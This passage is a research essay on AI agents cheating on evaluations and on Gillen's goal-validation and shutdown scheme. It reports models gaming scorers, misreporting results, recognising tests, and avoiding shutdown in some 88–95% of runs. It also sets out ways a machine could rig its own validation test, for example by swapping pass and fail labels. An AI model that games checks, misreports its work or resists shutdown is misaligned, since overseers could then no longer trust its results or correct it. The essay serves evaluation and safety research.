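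Goodhart Labs, where peralice works, is developing a benchmark of tasks with planted shortcuts. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall and hardly at all on most tasks, while the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. In the few runs that the graders flagged, Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers its solutions used, though peralice at first took the flags for false alarms and wondered whether Anthropic had solved the simplest kind of reward hacking. On a programming task with no planted shortcut, Fable 5.2 exploited accidental flaws in the scorer. In peralice's tentative view, it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved only at leaving recognisable bait alone.

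The same doubt applies to very low scores on other tests of this kind. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its task in 0.8% of scenarios in a new set of tests from the safety company Gray Swan, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra may be far more honest, but the rate alone cannot distinguish this from skill at spotting a test.

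Bait can also distort a measurement of ability. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動*, a Japanese news item, describes another finding from Goodhart Labs, which gave Fable 5.2 difficult arithmetic to do without a calculator. When the answer form could also serve as a calculator, the model rarely cheated, but it gave up within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs, compared with 6 of 19 when the form could not. It also got more answers right per run without the bait. The samples are small, and the researchers thought that the model was saving effort, not hiding its ability. Still, a test of its arithmetic that used the baited version would have underestimated its ability.

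Developers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic's reviewers use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, and criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The audit is too favourable if the model behaved better in those transcripts than it otherwise would have, but it may be too harsh if the model only became more cautious about harmless requests.

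### What restores some of the check's value

Isolating the scorer is the most direct defence against an agent that might read or alter it. In machine-learning work, the program that scores a model is often among the files the agent can edit. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) found that cheating was widespread in such workspaces and that locking the scorer curbed it but required some extra computing. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents tampered with the scorer in about half of ordinary runs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by about 88% without making the models worse at honest work. The same reduction in AISI's tests of GPT-5.4 would leave about 8 of 475 runs containing an attempt, down from 67.

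Isolation can fail, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and it doesn't stop a system from recognising the check. It is still worth having because it can work even when nobody knows what the agent will try.

Telling agents not to cheat takes less work but is less dependable. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that such instructions can sometimes manage the problem effectively. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest prompt reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, although with 23 tasks per prompt some of that could be chance. An instruction that appears only in the test also makes the test less like ordinary use, so the lower rate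 may not carry over.

New questions prevent a model from relying on leaked answers. Anthropic's reruns applied the same idea on a small scale by removing the leaks and showing which answers the model could still get. But new questions may be harder than the old ones, as Recht and colleagues suspected of their new ImageNet pictures, so a lower score doesn't prove that the old answers had leaked. *BAITBENCH* makes a drop easier to interpret by planting a shortcut in the public data and leaving it out of the held-out data. An agent that relies on the shortcut does well on the public data but worse on the held-out data, and the gap reveals that reliance.

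Fresh questions don't help if the model can recognise them as a test. Checks drawn from real use should be harder to recognise, because somebody actually wanted the tasks done. The evidence for such checks here is indirect. Fable 5.2 looked much more honest than Opus 5.5 on planted bait but not on a task with accidental flaws, which suggests that less artificial checks find faults that bait misses, though a single task cannot establish this. Real tasks also rarely come with an answer key, so developers need people or a fallible judge model to mark the results.

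The remedy with the most evidence behind it is to review how the system reached its result. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a language model to search the logs of its past evaluations. CAISI found both leaked solutions and gaming of the scorer, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. An AI judge that read the code also worked well for Gabor and colleagues on short programs. Kouremetis could separate honest from dishonest passes only because he had an audit of every run. Of the roughly 210 passes under his ordinary prompt, about 78 involved cheating. A review that caught nine in ten of these would leave about 8 among 140 accepted passes, raising the share of honest passes from 63% to 94%.

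Reviews are slow, and they too can miss cheating. Anthropic's improved method found 9 unintended solutions that its original method had missed in one set of Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp results, and peralice at first dismissed correct warnings. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated them, but it may have missed some. It also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

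Training may also make the record that reviewers depend on less reliable. Mazeika warns that reinforcement learning can inadvertently teach models to hide evidence of their behaviour from monitors. AISI expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve, and thinks training them not to cheat would be a more fundamental fix. For planners that know about the check, Gillen proposes changing the goal so that they have no reason to rig the check.

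## A goal that gives the system no reason to rig the check

A clever planner that knows its plan must pass a check will look for a way around the check. Gillen calls this the main flaw of his scheme. The second half of *Detect Goodhart and shut down* tries to fix it by changing the goal so that the planner gains more from an honest result than from passing.

### A goal with two branches

A fact-conditional goal has the form "pursue X if a certain fact holds, otherwise pursue Y". Gillen's examples include wanting to obey God if God exists and to maximise one's own happiness if not, and wanting diamonds if all swans are white and knowledge otherwise. Both branches are ends in themselves, and the fact only determines which one applies, so someone with the first goal doesn't obey God in order to be happy. Such goals are compatible with standard expected-utility theory as long as the fact counts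 as part of the outcome. Diamonds in a world where all swans are white and diamonds in a world with a black swan are then different outcomes and can have different utilities.

Gillen wraps the target goal *g* in a goal of this kind:

*u* = *g* if *h*, otherwise shut down,

where *h* is the fact that *g* is correctly specified. As before, *O* is the optimiser, *WM* is the world model and *q* is the validation goal. The machine takes these steps:

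1. It runs *O*(*WM*, *u*) to get a plan for the whole conditional goal, and starts to carry it out.
2. The right branch depends on *h*, so the plan includes a test early on.
3. For the test, the machine runs *O*(*WM*, *g*), which gives the plan *p* that it would make if *g* were its only goal.
4. It evaluates *WM*(*p*, *q*), which is true if the model predicts that *p* would also meet the validation goal.
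5. If the answer is true, the machine becomes more confident of *h* and goes on to pursue *g*. If the answer is false, it shuts down.

In the strawberry example, step 3 might return a plan to print a lump of gel. Step 4 would find no cells in the gel, and the machine would conclude that its goal was faulty and stop.

Gillen has the machine run the test itself because he hopes to extend the scheme to cases where the machine detects a violation only halfway through a plan. That would be useful, but stopping halfway can also do damage, as when a coffee machine shuts down while the kettle is on the stove.

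The machine also tests a different plan from the one it carries out. In the first half of the post, the designers check the plan the machine is about to execute. Here the machine tests *p* and then continues with the rest of its own plan, which also aims at *g* but may exploit a loophole that *p* does not. Designers could reduce this risk by requiring the machine to carry out *p* itself.

### Why an honest result is worth more than a pass

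Gillen compares the test to a blood test. A patient who hopes to be healthy could rig a negative result, but this would change only the report, and the patient needs the true result to know what to do next. Gillen wants *h* to be like the illness, something the machine can find out about but cannot change.

An example with invented utilities shows how this removes the reason to cheat. Suppose the machine is choosing between plan A and plan A+, and A+ achieves *g* a little better.

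| What the machine does | *g* is correctly specified | *g* is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out A+ | 10 | 0 |
| Carries out A | 8 | 0 |
| Shuts down | 0 | 5 |

Suppose also that *g* has a 60% chance of being sound, and that an honest test would show whether it is. If the machine runs the test and acts on the result, its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If it rigs the test to pass, it learns nothing and carries out A+ regardless, for an expected utility of 6. Rigging the test therefore lowers its expected utility by 2.

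More generally, if *P* is the probability that *g* is sound, an honest test is worth the smaller of 10*P* and 5(1 − *P*). At 60% this is 2 units, and at 99% it is only 0.05. A machine that is nearly certain that *g* is sound will therefore skip the test if running it takes even a little time or energy.

This depends on how the designers define *h*. If *h* simply meant "the test reported a pass", the machine could make *h* true by forging the report, and would get 10 for carrying out A+. Gillen says the machine must instead treat *h* like a logical fact or a fact about the past. The thousandth digit of pi is a logical fact, since a machine can calculate it but cannot change it. The output of a fixed program on fixed inputs is another. The program and inputs must be fixed because if *h* refers to whatever validation goal is in memory when the test runs, the machine can edit that goal. If *h*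 refers to the validation goal as the designers originally wrote it, editing the stored copy only destroys useful information.

### Learning a goal without steering it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define the property that *h* needs. They study agents that learn what their reward is while already acting to maximise it. Such an agent may be able to steer the learning towards a reward that is easy to get. The learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on what the world is like, so that learning consists entirely of finding out which world the agent is in:

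P(reward | history) = Σ P(reward | world) × P(world | history),

where the sum is over all possible worlds and the history is everything the agent has done and observed. They also define a weaker property. A process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change what it expects, on average, to end up being rewarded for.

In their example, a child asks only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, then becomes whichever that parent says. The banker's reward is easier to get.

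| What the child knows about the parents | Can the child steer the result? | Property |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but could both say either career | No, both give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either career, independently | Not on average, but the choice of parent matters if they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Yes, by choosing whom to ask | Riggable |

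The middle case can still go wrong, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses. White and black are each still 50% likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

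A machine in Gillen's scheme could do the same if *h* depended on the test's report. Suppose half of all goals are flawed, and the machine swaps the labels "pass" and "fail" before the test. The pass rate stays at 50%, so monitoring it would not reveal the swap, but the machine now pursues its goal only when the goal is flawed. It may have a reason to do this, since a goal with a loophole is often easier to satisfy.

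Armstrong and colleagues also ran experiments in a small simulated grid. Collecting money was worth 10 points if the agent's correct career was banker, and collecting a stethoscope was worth 1 point if it was doctor. The agent lost 0.1 points with each move. Until it asked a parent, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be correct. In one version, both parents would always say doctor. The ordinary agent learned never to ask and went straight for the money. It expected 4.9 points but scored −0.1 by the correct reward. A second agent's reward was set by what the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. This agent did not have to ask, and it collected the stethoscope for 0.9 points.

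Gillen says that the only evidence that should affect the machine's belief in *h* is a test that nobody has rigged. Taken too literally, this could make the machine behave like the agent that never asks. Suppose the machine can foresee that the test will fail, but has to keep its probability at 60% until it runs the test. It expects 6 units from going ahead untested and only 5 from failing and shutting down, so it avoids the test. Gillen's definition of *h* suggests a solution. It is about what would happen if the optimiser were to run, so a machine that can foresee a failure should already count *g* as flawed.

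Armstrong and colleagues use a similar counterfactual. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the message itself. If the instruction instead refers to what somebody would have written had the agent never been turned on, the agent can still write a message, but that message gives it no information about its reward. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable in this way, provided the designers can define the counterfactual.

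### The objection from preferences

The most serious challenge to the scheme in the comments came from Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI alignment and posts as EJT. He first asked how the machine could believe that it cannot influence the result. If its other beliefs are accurate, they imply that it can, so it must hold inconsistent beliefs, be wrong about something else as well, or realise that it can influence the result. Gillen replied that the machine has only true beliefs, and that it knows it could tamper with the test but its goal gives it no reason to.

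Thornley then asked what this goal looks like as a ranking of outcomes, and argued as follows:

1. To be useful, the machine must prefer some plan A+ to some other plan A when both pass validation.
2. Assume that its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Assume also that they are transitive, so that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
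3. If it has no preference between shutting down and A, it must prefer A+ to shutting down. It may then try to make A+ more likely to pass.
4. If it has no preference between shutting down and A+, it must prefer shutting down to A. It may then try to make A more likely to fail.
5. It cannot be indifferent in both cases, so it will sometimes have a reason to interfere with the test.

The argument is a version of a theorem from Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024). His example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference between the two lives in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to care when it shuts down.

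Gillen answered that Thornley's ranking leaves out *h*. With *h* included, the earlier table gives a complete and transitive ranking. The machine gets 10 for A+ with a sound goal, 8 for A with a sound goal, 5 for shutting down with a flawed goal and 0 for everything else. It does prefer A+ with a sound goal to shutting down with a flawed one, just as a patient prefers being healthy to being ill and treated. But rigging the test would leave the goal flawed, so the machine would end up carrying out A+ with a flawed goal, which is worth 0.

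I think this is a good answer to the argument as Thornley stated it. Steps 1 to 4 show that the machine has preferences about passing, but step 5 follows only if passing is valuable in itself. In Gillen's scheme, a pass is valuable only as information.

Thornley also doubted the medical comparison. Patients want true information because it helps them get what they want, but knowing whether a plan really passes validation seems useful to a machine only if it wants what people really want. Designers can't assume it does, because making a machine want that is the hard part. Gillen replied that he constructs *u* so that information about *h* is useful even if *g* is badly written. This is true by construction, but designers still have to put *u* into the machine. Writing *u* may be easier than writing a perfect *g*, because *h* refers to a calculation the machine can run and doesn't require a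 full account of human values. But Gillen admits that specifying this kind of belief in an advanced AI could be very difficult.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also answers another of Thornley's theorems by adding to the description of the outcome. Under that theorem, an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, assuming it is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button. Thorstad points out that a dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, yet prefer to drop it when asked. If histories include people's requests, an agent that cares about those requests need not be indifferent to manipulation. This answer requires an agent that cares about human preferences to some extent, whereas Gillen's machine requires only that *u* be exactly right.

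Thornley's remedy is to drop the requirement that the machine's preferences be complete. The machine would have no preference between any two outcomes that differ in whether its plan passes, so it would never sacrifice anything to influence the test. Gillen considers schemes based on indifference unnatural and says they create other problems. But Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, in which neither option is preferred and slightly improving one need not make it preferred. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also favours incomplete preferences, with the shutdown problem as one of its cases.

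Unlike Gillen's scheme, Thornley's approach has had some experimental testing. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small simulated grids to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents learned to choose at random between shorter and longer histories while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. The drawback, Thorstad explains, is that they pass up benefits that take longer to achieve. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that picks each length half the time collects about 50 coins on average instead of 100.

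### The planner inside the test

Thornley's point about false beliefs applies better to the simulated planner in step 3. If that planner knew the machine would check its plan against *q*, it would look for a plan that passes, and the result would no longer be good evidence about *g*. Gillen therefore wants the world model to believe during that call that it is back at step 1 and that the plan will go ahead immediately. The designers have to create this false belief deliberately.

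Gillen says the argument depends on this assumption but considers it reasonable, because machines and people often simulate other agents. A chess program predicts its opponent's moves without the simulated opponent noticing the simulation. But simulating a chess opponent requires only a board and rules, which contain no hint of a simulation. A planner for the real world needs a model of the building and its equipment, which may include clues such as the computer the planner runs on and the designers' notes about validation. Some current models already recognise tests without being told.

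The machine's beliefs from step 1 already include *h* and the way to test it, because the machine needed both to plan the test. If the designers copy those beliefs, they must also remove this knowledge from the copy, along with anything from which the planner could work it out.

One commenter suggested asking which output would achieve the goal in an imagined world, identical to the real one except that the AI has no checker. Gillen wasn't sure how this differed from his own proposal. The commenter also pointed out that a plan made for the imagined world could fail in the real one. For example, the plan might be to edit the AI's source code by moving to a certain place, pressing backspace a certain number of times and typing something new. The real source code also contains the checker, so the same keystrokes might delete part of the checker and break the program. Removing more from the imagined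 world makes it harder for the planner to detect the test, but also makes the plan less suitable for the real world.

### Making shutdown the better prize

In case the designers define *h* badly and the machine can manipulate it, Gillen adds what he calls an escape valve. He gives shutting down a higher utility than achieving *g*, so that a machine that rigs the test will rig it so that it fails. In the earlier table, this could mean raising the utility of shutting down with a flawed goal from 5 to 15. A machine that could choose the result would then choose to fail and shut down, because failing is worth 15 and passing is worth 10. With the original value of 5, it would have rigged the test so that it passed.

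If *h* is well defined, the higher value should do little harm, because shutting down with a sound goal is still worth 0. But some doubt will usually remain after a pass. If shutting down with an unsound goal is worth 15, the machine carries on only if its estimated probability that *g* is sound is above 60%, since 0.6 × 10 = 0.4 × 15. If it is worth 1,000, the estimate must be above 99%, so the machine might shut down after nearly every pass.

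*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful. If Gillen's machine always shut down, its designers could not immediately tell whether it was rigging the test, its goals were flawed, or they had set the value of shutdown too high. They might lower that value until the machine did some work. But once the value fell below 10, a machine that could manipulate *h* would rig the test to pass, and the designers might think they had solved the problem.

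Somebody also has to write the shutdown goal, and the scheme has no held-out check on it. One commenter joked that a machine that valued shutdown highly might keep copying itself to shut down the copies, and then move on to people. A more ordinary worry is that a machine told to shut down, like the one that kept refilling its cauldron, might take drastic steps to be slightly more certain of its goal, which here means that nobody would ever turn it back on.

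### A machine whose parts people understand

The scheme assumes that an AI has an optimiser and a world model that designers can separate. They must be able to run the optimiser on *g* alone, insert *h* into the world model and control the world model's beliefs during the test. Gillen considers this an adequate approximation for advanced AI, but he says that people would have to understand the AI's algorithms, including how it stores its goals and updates its beliefs, before they could modify it to build the scheme. He also ignores the possibility that the world model's basic concepts change as it learns, in which case *g*, *q* and *h* might no longer refer to what the designers meant.

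If designers had such a machine, Gillen thinks the scheme would have an advantage over a similar idea of Byrnes's, in which the AI wants to ask people for clarification. He claims the scheme's goal is reflectively stable, meaning the machine would have no reason to rewrite it. In the earlier example, replacing *u* with plain *g* would lead the machine to carry out A+ even if *g* was flawed. Judged by *u*, this is worth 6 instead of 8.

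Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a great deal in advance. In Gillen's scheme, the machine may be able to influence the designers if they can correct *q* after it has started. But if they can't, any mistake in *q* is permanent for that run, and the faulty tests in coding benchmarks suggest there will be mistakes.

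The language models behind today's agents have no separate, readable place for *g*. A developer could tell a model to stop if its goal looks flawed, but the model could ignore that instruction, and the instruction would lack the structure that makes honest testing worthwhile in Gillen's scheme. In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues told 13 models, partway through a set of maths problems, that requesting another problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When explicitly told to allow shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always complied once the instruction explained how to shut down, so confusion may account for much of the resistance.

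*ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test, which can show whether the agent stops when told to. Gillen's scheme also requires the machine to test its own goal honestly and to stop without being told. A small simulated grid like the one Armstrong and colleagues used would be a sensible place to try the scheme, because the designers could write the optimiser and the world model by hand and see whether the machine ever preferred a rigged test.
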